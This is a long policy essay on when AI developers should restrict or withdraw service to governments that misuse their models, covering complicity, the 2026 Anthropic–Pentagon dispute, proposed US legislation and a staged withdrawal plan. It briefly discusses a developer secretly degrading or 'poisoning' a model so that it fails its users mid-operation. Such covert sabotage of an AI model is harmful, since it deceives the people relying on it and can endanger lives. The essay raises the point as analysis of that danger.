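Exit requires much more concern for others. Boycotters give up something they wanted, and selfish customers buy much of what the boycotters don't. In the model, nobody boycotts if even the most caring people value the harm at less than three-quarters of the cost of cleaning it up. If cleaning up costs 100, a person who gives others 40 percent of the weight and values the harm at 60 won't boycott, because 60 is below the threshold of 75. The same calculation applies to selling shares.

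This result depends on the strong assumptions that everybody knows how much harm the company does, that boycotters can commit to their boycott, and that the shareholders' vote binds the company. If most investors are purely selfish, exit works better than voting, although neither generally produces the best result. Exit can also push companies into changes that cost more than the harm they prevent.

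The finding applies most directly to a developer's own shareholders, who could vote for it to drop an abusive customer. But at Microsoft in 2025, only about 26 percent of votes supported even a report on the company's due diligence. Some shareholders may have disputed the facts, a possibility the model excludes. Broccardo and colleagues point out that fund managers may also think the law requires them to vote only in their clients' financial interests.

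The model doesn't cover private persuasion, and a supplier has no vote in the government's decisions, so the model doesn't show that a developer should stay and talk to an abusive government.

The paper also briefly discusses workers who boycott an employer with no competitors. If enough of them refuse to work for a polluter, it stops polluting to get them back, and they lose nothing by boycotting. This is a closer parallel because a government may be almost the only buyer of some military AI systems. But an employer needs many workers, while a government may need only one good AI supplier, so nearly all the capable developers would have to refuse.

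The economists also acknowledge that their model takes people's values as fixed. Exit may change more minds than a shareholder vote, because a boycott gets into the news every time somebody famous joins. They cite a study of 90 American boycotts, 24 of which at least partly achieved their aims, though it did not show whether this was because of lost sales or bad publicity.

### Refusing to take part, whatever others do

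A developer might accept that leaving will help nobody and still think it should leave, because a company should not take part in grave abuse even if others will.

Christensen retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams that helps to test this idea. A soldier is about to murder 20 villagers but tells a traveler, Jim, that he will spare 19 if Jim kills one. Many people who deny that good results can justify any act still think Jim may do it, because the one villager will die anyway and 19 others will live. In Victor Tadros's version, the soldier intends to kill one villager, and Jim gets some jellybeans if he does it instead. The villager is no worse off, but Tadros thinks it is surely wrong for Jim to kill.

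A developer that keeps a contract only because a rival would otherwise take it is much like the second Jim, since it gains revenue while the victims gain nothing. One that stays because it prevents most of the abuse is closer to the first. Neither comparison is exact, because Jim intends to kill, while a supplier usually only foresees that its client may do harm. Christensen suggests that the supplier may still be exploiting the victims by treating their misfortune as a chance to profit.

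Christensen also offers a reply for people who judge acts only by their results. Victims may reasonably see a sale as a sign that the seller doesn't care about them, and each new seller adds to the insult even if the number of weapons stays the same. This reply is weak for secret surveillance, because people who don't know that an agency is using a company's model can't feel insulted by the company.

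Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) offers a more useful account for AI suppliers. It defines complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that somebody else commits. A contributor is complicit if it acts voluntarily and either knows that it is contributing to a wrong or is at fault for not knowing. It doesn't have to share the wrongdoer's purpose, so a developer that helps a security service choose people to torture can be complicit even if it only wants to be paid.

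Complicity comes in degrees. *On complicity and compromise: a précis* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) explains that the degree depends partly on how close the contribution is to the wrong and whether anyone can reverse it. It also depends on what the paper calls centrality, meaning how many of the possible ways of committing the wrong need the contribution. If the service could use any of five models, each developer's part is less central than if there were only one. Replaceability can therefore reduce a developer's complicity, but it doesn't remove it. Otherwise all five developers could supply the service and none would be complicit, because each could point to the other four.

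Critics can object that this reasoning puts a company's moral purity ahead of the victims. If a developer's presence reduces the number of people tortured from 100 to 50, it would struggle to justify leaving to the 50 people it had spared. Lepora and Goodin accept that complicity, though still wrong in itself, may be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. To meet this demanding condition, the developer would need evidence that it was preventing torture and that nobody could prevent it without also helping the torturers.

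Complicity also seems to extend to a great many suppliers, since the security service needs electricity, paper and office software too. The differences of degree partly answer this objection. A company that sells the service a word processor contributes much less than one whose engineers tune its interrogation list, and it may not know what the service writes with it.

The argument for leaving to avoid complicity is strongest when the abuse is grave, the developer knows about it and the developer has little influence over it. IHRB similarly concludes from its work on Myanmar that avoiding complicity should be one of the main reasons for a company to leave, and that a company may have to leave if staying gives it little or no meaningful leverage. The UN Guiding Principles likewise make no exception for a company that contributes to abuse but would be replaced by a rival. But a developer that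 leaves only to avoid complicity should not tell the public that it has protected anyone, because the victims may be no safer.

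## Should a company restrict what an elected government may lawfully do?

A developer that stops serving a government to avoid complicity has judged that the government is doing something gravely wrong. Few people would question that judgment about a dictatorship that tortured prisoners, but many more would if the government were elected and its use of the model were lawful.

### The case for leaving the decision to the government

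During the dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies write regulations, so letting one company add its own policies "is not democratic" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026).

Voters who dislike a surveillance program can elect a new president or legislature, and people it harms can sometimes sue, but the public can't vote out an AI company's directors. In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026) agrees with both of Anthropic's red lines but objects that the company was deciding for almost 350 million Americans what their military could do with a critical technology. Anyone who likes those red lines can test this objection by imagining a developer whose owner dislikes a particular ally and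 forbids the army to use its model to defend that ally.

A supplier's veto could also get people killed. Michael gave two examples in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI use*: a drone swarm that moves faster than people can react, and a Chinese hypersonic missile that defenders have 90 seconds to shoot down. In March, he raised the possibility that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it useless to the military, according to Fortune (2026). The United States was then at war with Iran and was using Claude to help identify potential targets.

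Company restrictions also make government operations less predictable. A general planning next year's operations can't know whether a supplier will have a new owner or a stricter usage policy by then. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a June order on AI in national security, President Trump said US forces need "full confidence that those tools will be available when they matter most". He described an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" from the democratic process to the people who carry out a mission. A commander in that chain has to answer for a failed operation. If a supplier's software refused an order at a critical moment, the supplier might lose a contract, but its chief executive could not be court-martialed.

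These officials accept some limits on AI, but they think elected officials should set them. Michael said the Pentagon wanted guardrails "tuned for military applications", and Trump's memorandum prohibits unlawful surveillance.

### The case for a supplier's right to decline

A company that refuses to do something for a government is not forbidding the government to do it. In *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander similarly argues that if the Pentagon doesn't want restrictions, it shouldn't sign contracts that impose them, and can buy from someone else. He thinks citizens must obey the law but have no further duty to do work for the government that violates their conscience. If a law did compel Anthropic to supply the Pentagon, he says, the company should obey it or accept the punishment for civil disobedience.

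Michael's missile example is weak against a carefully written limit, since a contract can exempt automatic defenses against incoming missiles, as Turner's framework does. Some limits are also more like safety warnings than policies, as when an aircraft maker tells an air force not to exceed a certain speed. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told DefenseScoop that she hoped Anthropic was asking about the military's goals so that it could help achieve them safely, because the technology "fails in unpredictable ways". The democratic objection is much weaker against a limit that the developer would lift once the model became reliable.

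The objection has more force against limits on surveillance, where the developer's main reply is that the law is out of date. Amodei argued that AI can combine location records, browsing history and social connections, each harmless by itself, into a picture of any American's life (Fortune, 2026). If an analyst needs a day to do this for one person, profiling a million people would take 4,000 analysts a year of 250 working days, and the government would have to hire and pay them all and trust them to keep quiet. An AI model removes that practical limit without any change in the law.

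Michael's account of how Congress makes law is accurate, but Congress has not voted on most of these uses. They are lawful largely because older statutes don't address them. Rosen adds in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, are internal policy rather than statute. A company that objects to such a use is disagreeing with the executive branch and may not be defying any decision by Congress.

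Secrecy weakens the courts' role too. Alexander points out that if a program were classified, a supplier that suspected a crime probably couldn't mention it in public, let alone challenge it. Ryan writes in *When the Guardrails Come Off* (2026) that oversight shifts from public accountability to "executive trust" when the means of checking are classified. Secrecy undermines company limits just as much, because a developer can't enforce them without seeing how an agency uses its model. Ryan therefore wants legislators to create independent review bodies whose members have security clearances and can check that the safeguards in a contract work.

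### Refusing, limiting and interfering

Refusing to supply a model is the easiest kind of restriction to reconcile with democracy. Suppose an army wants a model to pick out vehicles in drone footage. If the developer refuses, the army has to find another supplier or build its own model, but it keeps its authority to analyze the footage.

The developer could instead supply the model under a contract that forbids using it to choose targets. The government would have agreed to this limit and could have refused it, so calling it a "veto" is misleading. Gantt worries that officials may accept such terms quietly, and that voters will never learn what their government gave up or what it wanted to do.

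Interference during use is far more dangerous. If the developer switched off the model in the middle of a battle, or secretly made it miss certain vehicles, commanders would be relying on software that no longer worked as they expected. Soldiers and civilians could die because of a decision no official had agreed to. A contract could openly give the developer a right to suspend the service. That would remove the deception, but a suspension could still put people in danger, so even an agreed one needs warning and an exception for emergencies.

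Trump's memorandum is aimed mainly at interference but may reach further. Agencies must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that US forces depend on. On a strict reading, this could rule out a cloud service whose filters block certain requests, which is how OpenAI planned to enforce its red lines. But the wording may permit such filters if the government knows about and approves them. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the policy. They can grant waivers of up to a year, and developers can still decline to bid.

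### What Principles 11 and 23 add

Under Principle 11 of the UN Guiding Principles, a company's responsibility goes beyond national law, whatever the state itself does. A developer therefore can't justify helping to track peaceful protesters just by showing that the tracking was legal.

But the commentary in Shift's *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* also warns companies not to undermine a state's ability to meet its human rights obligations. Governments have a duty to protect people's lives, so a developer that disabled an air defense system to protest a surveillance program could itself endanger human rights. The principle also covers only harm in which the company is involved, so it gives the company no authority over the rest of the government's conduct.

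Principle 23 covers conflicts between national law and international human rights. According to Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 23*, companies should comply with all applicable laws and respect human rights, "seek ways to honour" human rights principles when requirements conflict, and treat the risk of causing or contributing to gross abuses as a legal compliance issue.

In most disputes over lawful use, the law permits something without requiring the company to help. A statute that lets police buy location records doesn't require any developer to analyze them. The developer can therefore both obey the law and respect human rights by turning down the work.

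They would conflict if the government ordered the developer to supply its model, as Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act. Under the commentary, a company in that position should protect people's rights as far as it can and keep evidence that it tried. It could challenge the order in court, ask for written instructions, supply only what the order required and publish what the law allowed. Principle 23 doesn't say whether the company should break the law if these steps fail.

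The principles also leave room for honest disagreement about what human rights require. Privacy is not absolute, and a government may have good reason to read a suspected bomber's messages. A developer that invoked human rights against every policy it disliked would deserve criticism for trying to govern. A developer that objects on human rights grounds should be able to name the right at stake and the people affected, and explain why the government's safeguards are inadequate.

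### Are company limits a substitute for public law?

Gantt accepts that Anthropic had a legal right to set its terms, and calls the Pentagon's response an abuse of power. But he argues that terms like these protect the public poorly, because a new chief executive or board could quietly revise them. Anthropic had already weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when its models are too dangerous to release. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, said unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". In June 2026, Anthropic filed for a stock market listing at a valuation near $1 trillion. Gantt expects its new shareholders to make an expensive red line harder to keep.

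He also thinks private limits reduce the pressure for legislation. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, legislators would have had no reason to hold a hearing. He prefers the example of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which Congress passed after a Senate investigation exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI.

Legislation can also come too late to prevent harm. The FBI began its secret program against domestic political groups in 1956, 22 years before the act. New legislation doesn't always restrict surveillance, either. When Congress amended the act in 2008, after another scandal, this time over warrantless wiretapping, it let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants and gave immunity to phone companies that had helped with the wiretapping.

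The events of 2026 also count against the claim that company limits reduce the pressure for legislation, since legislators introduced several bills on the disputed uses after Anthropic's refusal. Gantt could fairly reply that this happened only because the Pentagon refused the terms and the argument became public. A developer can address much of this objection by publishing its limits and asking the legislature to replace them with law.

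Nguyen and Horowitz also look to Congress in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, who led AI adoption at the National Security Agency, argues that the authority to set these limits belongs to Congress. Horowitz, who worked on military AI policy at the Pentagon, warns that parts of the administration might not feel bound by the rules Congress sets. A statute is a stronger safeguard than a contract, but it still depends on officials obeying it and courts being able to enforce it.

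### What Congress has proposed

On March 17, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, 18 days after Trump banned Anthropic's products. According to Slotkin's office (2026), the bill would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization, and from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons. Senator Gillibrand introduced a bill in June that would also ban the use of AI in nuclear targeting, according to her office (2026).

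A third bill, from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would prohibit using military AI "for mass surveillance of persons inside the United States", according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). This wording would protect immigrants and foreign visitors as well as citizens.

The Coons–Reed bill has advanced furthest in Congress. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's Republican majority accepted much of it into the annual defense bill in June. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and the systems would have to record how they selected targets. AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon. But on domestic surveillance, where the law is most out of date, the committee's text is less specific than the rival bills.

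The House bill, by contrast, would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures to identify the commanders responsible for each use of force (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The House committee's version would also extend the policy to AI that plans missions and selects targets (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). The policy would then apply to software that only recommends targets, which Anthropic's red lines did not cover.

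Neither version would necessarily give Anthropic what it wanted on weapons. The Senate text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the Pentagon's existing directive. Basumallik and colleagues explain that under this standard a person can assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. If Congress passed such a rule after a proper debate, a developer could still decline to help build the weapons, but it could no longer argue that it was filling a gap in the law.

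*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the House had passed its defense authorization bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee. The previous year's defense act is already law but doesn't settle the disputed uses. It requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of waiving its autonomous weapons policy, and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028.

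Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* reports that Representative Sam Liccardo proposed an amendment to stop agencies from blacklisting companies that decline to deploy high-risk technology. It failed in committee 16–25, along party lines.

### Harder cases

#### Lawful surveillance of foreigners

Suppose an elected government wants to process every phone call in a neighboring country, and its own law allows this. The people making the calls can't vote in its elections and probably can't sue in its courts. The democratic argument for deference is therefore weaker than it is for domestic surveillance, yet American developers have tended to restrict domestic surveillance more. Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's prohibited mass surveillance of foreigners. Anthropic's general usage policy did forbid tracking anyone without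 consent, as Breaking Defense pointed out, but the company gave up that wider protection in its talks with the Pentagon.

The government has a strong case against restrictions on foreign surveillance, because its citizens have a right to protection from attack, other countries spy on them, and a developer that restrains only its own government may help a worse one. These reasons justify intercepting the calls of a missile program's engineers much better than they justify recording everyone. A developer could support the targeted interception and refuse the mass recording without claiming to decide foreign policy.

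#### A democracy whose courts are weakening

Imagine a government wins a fair election, removes the judges who rule against it, and then asks a developer to extend a counterterrorism contract to cover "extremist" political groups. The law permits this, but the argument for deference depends on courts being able to correct the government, and they may no longer be able to. Ryan, who spent three decades working in fragile and post-conflict countries, has seen governments justify surveillance powers as counterterrorism and gradually start using them for political monitoring.

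A company's executives may be tempted to conclude that democracy is failing whenever their preferred party loses, so their judgment would be more reliable if they based it on facts that people of any party could check, such as whether the government obeys court orders and whether the people it targets can bring a case. The developer could then refuse the extension while continuing to serve the tax office. It would do best to write these tests into the first contract, before anyone knows which party they will affect.

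#### An authoritarian client with a health service

A government that holds no free elections can't claim democratic authority, but if its health ministry uses a model to read X-rays, withdrawing the model could harm patients who had no say in who governs them. Withdrawal could also weaken the state's ability to provide health care, and the commentary to Principle 11 gives companies a reason to avoid that.

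The security service may want the same data. After a protest, it might ask the hospital system to list everyone treated for a gunshot wound. If national law requires the developer to hand over such records, Principle 23 applies. The developer can prepare by designing the service so that it never holds patients' names, which leaves much less to hand over. If the developer can't keep the X-ray service separate from the search for protesters, the medical benefit alone no longer justifies providing the service.

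#### A supplier with no rival

Alexander's argument that the Pentagon can buy from another company holds only if there is another supplier, and he concedes that AI might otherwise be a national security issue. The concern had some basis, since DefenseScoop reported in February 2026 that Claude was the only leading language model authorized for the Pentagon's classified networks. Nguyen describes the US government more generally as a customer of technology that it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

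A sole supplier's refusal comes closest to a veto and is the most likely to prevent harm, because no competitor can take over the work. Such a developer could stop a program of mass detention or leave a country unable to detect an attack, and the public would have little control over which it did.

If a company is the government's sole supplier, a legislature could reasonably require it to serve the government on published terms, with fair payment and a right to go to court, as many countries require electricity monopolies to serve every household. The law would need an exception for gross human rights abuses, because otherwise it would only transfer the company's dangerous power to the government. Without such a law, a sole supplier has more reason than a company with competitors to refuse only grave abuses and to announce what it will refuse before the government comes to depend on the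 model.

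## How should a withdrawal be carried out?

A developer that has announced in advance what it will refuse must still work out how to stop supplying a government that goes ahead anyway. The Ethical Trading Initiative treats leaving as a process that begins long before a company wants to go and continues after the contract ends. An AI developer can follow much the same order as a company leaving a factory, but it has to allow for a client that keeps secrets and can imprison people.

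### Before signing

The International Chamber of Commerce's *Guidance on Responsible Business in Challenging Contexts* (2024) says companies should prepare a response plan for each high-risk country, ideally when they enter it. The plan should list warning signs and the triggers for acting on them. The best triggers are facts that both the developer and the client can check, such as a court finding that the police used the model on journalists, or the client's failure to produce logs within five days. If the trigger were "a serious decline in human rights", the two sides would end up arguing about what counts as serious.

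The contract should say how the service will end. The Ethical Trading Initiative reproduces a model clause that requires a party ending a contract to consider the harm this may do, work with the other side to reduce it, and give reasonable notice. Giving notice suits a benefits office, but a secret police unit could use the time to copy its files. The contract should require months of notice for ending a service, but let the developer suspend a single function without notice if there is credible evidence of grave abuse.

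A handover plan should name who will run the service next, how the client will get its files in a format another system can read, how long the developer will help, and who pays.

The developer may be unable to add these rights later. Under a rule that GSA, the US purchasing agency, published in the Federal Register (2018), a supplier's material change to its standard terms binds the government only if both sides agree to it. If a developer rewrites its usage policy after a scandal, the old version may still govern the contract.

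### On credible evidence of abuse

The developer should preserve records first, because every later step will warn the client. Systems often delete logs automatically after a set period. The developer should copy account settings, support requests, emails, bills and, if the contract allows, prompts and outputs. These copies may contain victims' names, so an outside custodian should hold them under seal.

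Some contracts may forbid a developer to keep evidence of abuse after it withdraws. GSA's March 2026 draft clause would have required suppliers to delete all government data when a contract ended and certify the deletion, according to JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*. The same draft would have required suppliers to keep evidence of security incidents for 90 days, as Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) reports. A government that wants evidence kept after a hack can hardly object in principle to keeping evidence of abuse. Deletion rules protect citizens' privacy, so an exception for such evidence should cover only sealed records that a court or regulator might need.

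Next, the developer should restrict the disputed function. This protects people while the facts are unclear, and the developer can reverse it if the report is wrong. The developer should also block bulk exports of the data involved, since Unit 8200 had reportedly moved its archive before Microsoft acted. If the evidence is thin and the possible harm is modest, the developer should ask for an explanation before it restricts anything.

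The client should have a few days to explain itself in writing. It may have a good answer, for example that a supposed list of protesters is really a list of people injured at a protest. The developer's letter should not quote a leaked document too closely, because the wording could identify the person who leaked it.

Meanwhile, the developer should find out what the people affected want. Contacting them directly may be dangerous. If the police have a list of protesters, for example, they may also read those protesters' messages. Lawyers and human rights groups can often speak for the people affected, and they might know whether a sudden shutdown would lead the police to make arrests early. The developer should not show the lawyers or groups the list unless they need it to warn people and can keep it safe.

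### Who would be harmed by the departure?

Before leaving, a developer should work out who depends on the service, starting with people who use public services. BIICL asks who, if anyone, will provide an essential service after a company exits. An exit may also force other businesses to leave. If a developer closes every account in a country, a hospital whose software runs on the developer's model loses that software, even if the hospital has no connection with the abuse.

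Local employees need a separate plan. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Sustainable business network offers companies in Myanmar seven practical steps* advises companies leaving Myanmar to give everyone involved reasonable notice and to make sure staff keep receiving income or other support. But B4Ukraine's *Redefining ‘Responsible Exit’ in the Context of the Crime of Aggression*, a report from a coalition that wants companies to leave Russia, warns that announcing an exit can put employees at risk of detention. A developer can give notice and still protect its staff by getting those in danger out of the country before it announces anything. After the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, for example, Goldman Sachs transferred Moscow staff to other countries, and Deutsche Bank moved IT workers to Germany.

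A developer should not use this assessment as an excuse to stay. B4Ukraine found that many companies still in Russia cited the harm that leaving would do, but that most had not investigated it properly. If people are being arrested, a developer might limit the assessment to a week and keep the abusive function switched off during that time.

### Immediate cut-off or phased exit?

An immediate cut-off ends the developer's part in the abuse and gives the client little time to move data. A phased exit protects people who depend on the service, but it can prolong the abuse.

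Companies that left Russia show the risks of leaving quickly and of leaving slowly. The French bank Société Générale agreed to sell its Russian business on April 11, 2022, and completed the sale on May 18, at a loss of about €3.2 billion. The buyer had links to the oligarch Vladimir Potanin, who may have got a bargain. Unilever kept making goods and paying taxes in Russia until it left in October 2024. The Danish insulation maker Rockwool stayed, arguing that leaving would only hand a working business to the Russian state. The state seized its four factories in January 2026 anyway, and the Russian subsidiary then announced a donation of 600 million rubles to support Russian soldiers.

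B4Ukraine concludes from such cases that companies should leave early, while they still have some control over their assets. Its argument relies heavily on the taxes that companies pay to a state at war, which matter less for an AI developer that runs its service from abroad. But the point about control applies strongly to AI, because a client that expects to lose access to a model has a strong incentive to copy whatever it can.

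A developer can often withdraw the functions covered by a contract at different speeds, depending on whether each one helps the abuse and whether stopping it immediately would cause people serious harm.

| | Stopping today would seriously harm people | Stopping today would not |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps the abuse** | Separate out the abusive part and stop it | Stop at once |
| **Does not help the abuse** | Phase out, with a handover | End with ordinary notice |

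If the developer can't separate the abusive part from the rest, it has to compare the harm of continuing with the harm of stopping. If it decides that stopping would be worse, it should keep only the minimum service running, until a fixed date.

This rule works less well when the product is a general-purpose model, because an official who loses the account for ranking protesters can paste the same names into the account for benefit claims. The developer therefore has to restrict the remaining account, for example by accepting only the fields on a claim form and returning only a draft decision. If the client won't accept such limits, the developer hasn't separated the two uses.

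### What a developer can take back

An AI deployment leaves more behind than an account.

| Part of the deployment | What the developer can do | What it can't take back |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Cancel accounts within minutes | Answers the client already has |
| Fine-tuned model on the developer's servers | Disable it and seal a copy as evidence | The client's training data, which could tune another model |
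| Delivered weights | End the license, stop updates and demand deletion | The working copy and any duplicates |
| Stored prompts and outputs | Lock whatever is on its own servers | Anything the client downloaded |
| Integrator's copies | Make the integrator stop, delete and certify | Copies the integrator has passed on |
| Support staff | Reassign them and close their logins | The code, manuals and training they provided |

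A security service that wants to keep a model can sign a certificate of deletion and keep the model anyway. The certificate is still worth getting, because a false one could help the developer or a victim in court.

B4Ukraine recommends "capability extraction", in which a company removes what it can and disables the rest, so that an abusive state does not end up with a working business. The German software company SAP let its maintenance contracts in Russia expire. Cisco's Russian subsidiary reportedly destroyed unsold equipment worth tens of millions of dollars.

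Wiping servers can destroy evidence, so an AI developer must make a sealed copy first. Stopping all updates can leave a benefits system open to hackers, so the developer should keep providing security fixes for any service it is phasing out. If a license expires, it should do so openly and on an agreed date, not through a hidden switch.

### If the developer sells the business

A developer that sells the unit serving a government needs to know who is buying it. The UNEP Finance Initiative advises sellers to check a buyer's social and environmental record, its experience in the industry and whether it has a plausible plan for meeting human rights requirements. Sellers should also put those requirements into the sale contract and encourage managers who take them seriously to stay.

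A seller can learn a lot by asking the buyer questions. During the dispute over the sale of Telenor's Myanmar business, the executive director of M1 Group, the buyer, called civil society's human rights concerns "completely irrelevant", according to SOMO's *Telenor’s exit from Myanmar*. A seller should also find out who will ultimately own the business, who is paying for it, and what else the buyer sells to the same government.

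Promises in a sale contract are hard to enforce once the seller has its money. An AI developer has an advantage because it can sell the local business but keep the model, and give the buyer a license that ends if the buyer resumes the abuse. It should also end the abusive contract and remove the related data before the sale. If no acceptable buyer appears, the developer should close the unit and accept the loss.

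### Remedy after leaving

Under Principle 22 of the UN Guiding Principles, companies that have caused or contributed to harm should "provide for or cooperate in" remedy "through legitimate processes" (quoted in Global NAPs, *Guiding Principle 22*). Ending the contract doesn't cancel this responsibility. If a developer's engineers helped the police build a list in March, someone was arrested because of it in April, and the developer left in June, the developer should still help remedy the harm to that person.

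Remedy differs from the support a company gives people affected by its departure. Severance pay, for example, supports a local engineer who loses a job but does nothing for a protester in jail.

The Ethical Trading Initiative suggests monitoring the effects of an exit for about six months and keeping complaint channels open during that time. Six months is probably too short for surveillance, because a person may not learn until trial, a year later, that a model picked them out. The developer should keep its sealed records at least until the deadline for legal claims passes.

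#### When the records are classified

A developer may want to help victims but be unable to show them the evidence without committing a crime. It can still ask the government to declassify the records. It can also give them to an inspector or judge with the right clearance and, if the law allows, tell a court that relevant records exist. When victims allege crimes, the commentary to Principle 22 says remedy will typically require cooperation with the courts.

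The developer can also offer remedies that don't depend on identifying anyone. For example, it could pay into an independent fund for the legal defense of arrested protesters, without confirming who was on the list. The fund would probably help some people the model never ranked, but that is a minor drawback compared with the benefit of reaching the people on the list.

Unless secrecy law forbids it, the developer should publish when it supplied the service, what kind of work the model did, why the developer withdrew, and what the client still has. A developer may be inclined to leave out the last item because it is embarrassing, but protesters who read only that a company has "ended" a surveillance program may wrongly think they are safe. The developer should not publish victims' names or anything that could expose a source.

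A company's lawyers may resist all this because an admission could be used in a lawsuit. In guidance that Global NAPs reproduces, the Czech government advises businesses that it may often be better to admit errors they can't dispute and then try to reach an agreement.

### A worked example

Suppose a ministry uses a developer's hosted model to process benefit claims. A human rights lawyer sends the developer a leaked file in which the same model has ranked 2,000 protesters by how much arresting each one would weaken their movement. The developer finds that one of its support engineers helped write the instructions for the ranking.

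The ministry receives 3,000 benefit claims each working day. Its 50 clerks can each check 60 a day with the model's help but only 20 without it. If the developer cut off all access, the clerks would process 1,000 claims a day and the backlog would grow by 2,000 a day. After a month of 20 working days, 40,000 people would be waiting for money. To keep up without a model, the ministry would need another 100 clerks.

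| Time | Protester ranking | Benefit claims |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Seals the records, then blocks the ranking and bulk exports | Keeps the service running |
| Day 2 | Asks the ministry to explain within five days; consults lawyers and rights groups | Limits the account to claim forms |
| Day 7 | Receives a reply that the list was for "crowd safety", which the logs contradict | Finishes assessing who depends on the service |
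| Day 8 | Ends the use permanently and disables the fine-tuned model | Gives six months' notice |
| Months 1–2 | Sets up a legal defense fund | Helps the ministry test a replacement and hire clerks |
| Months 3–5 | Answers requests from courts and regulators | Moves a third of claims to the replacement each month |
| Month 6 | Publishes what it can about the case | Stays on standby, then closes the account |
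| Month 12 | Reviews whether the fund is reaching people | Checks whether claimants are still getting paid |

The developer also ends the benefits work. The ministry lied about the ranking and refused an outside audit, so the developer can't trust it with a general-purpose model for long. If the ministry had admitted the abuse, deleted the list and accepted the audit, the developer could reasonably have kept processing claims.

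The plan also needs a response to cheating. If somebody uses a claim form in month 3 to submit protesters' names, the developer should block that route the same day and shorten the handover, even if this makes some payments late.

The ministry still has the ranked list it downloaded before day 1. The developer can't retrieve it, so the most urgent way it can help is to ask the lawyers in the first week how to safely warn the people on the list. The developer also owes those people a remedy because its engineer helped with the instructions.

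### What if governments refuse these terms?

A government might object that no ministry should build a public service on a model whose supplier may leave. This is a good reason for long notice and a handover plan, which also protect the ministry. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and that was not enough, so governments should want their suppliers to plan for an orderly exit.

Governments will more often refuse the right to suspend a function without notice. Their contracts tend to put their needs first, and a 2018 Federal Register rule places a list of government terms above a supplier's standard ones. Governments do make some concessions. For example, Crowell & Moring notes that GSA's June 2026 draft clause capped suppliers' liability for decommissioning costs and required written notice and a chance to fix problems before the government ended a contract for cause. Those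 concessions protect suppliers from the government but wouldn't let a supplier stop an abuse.

A developer that can't get a right to suspend can ask for a short contract that doesn't renew automatically, then let it expire if it wants to leave, as Google did with Maven. But even a year is too long to wait if the police are using the model to find people to torture. The developer can also supply only a tool with few other uses, such as one that reads claim forms.

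A developer can carry out much of the plan without the government's consent. It can set its own triggers, keep its own business records, host the model itself, and decide in advance how to get its employees out. The Ethical Trading Initiative says that a contract or national law that forbids leaving is no reason to stay in a relationship involving severe abuse. A developer in that position may have to break the contract and pay damages. A large company can probably afford that, but a start-up with one big government client may not survive it, so the start-up has more reason to turn down the contract.
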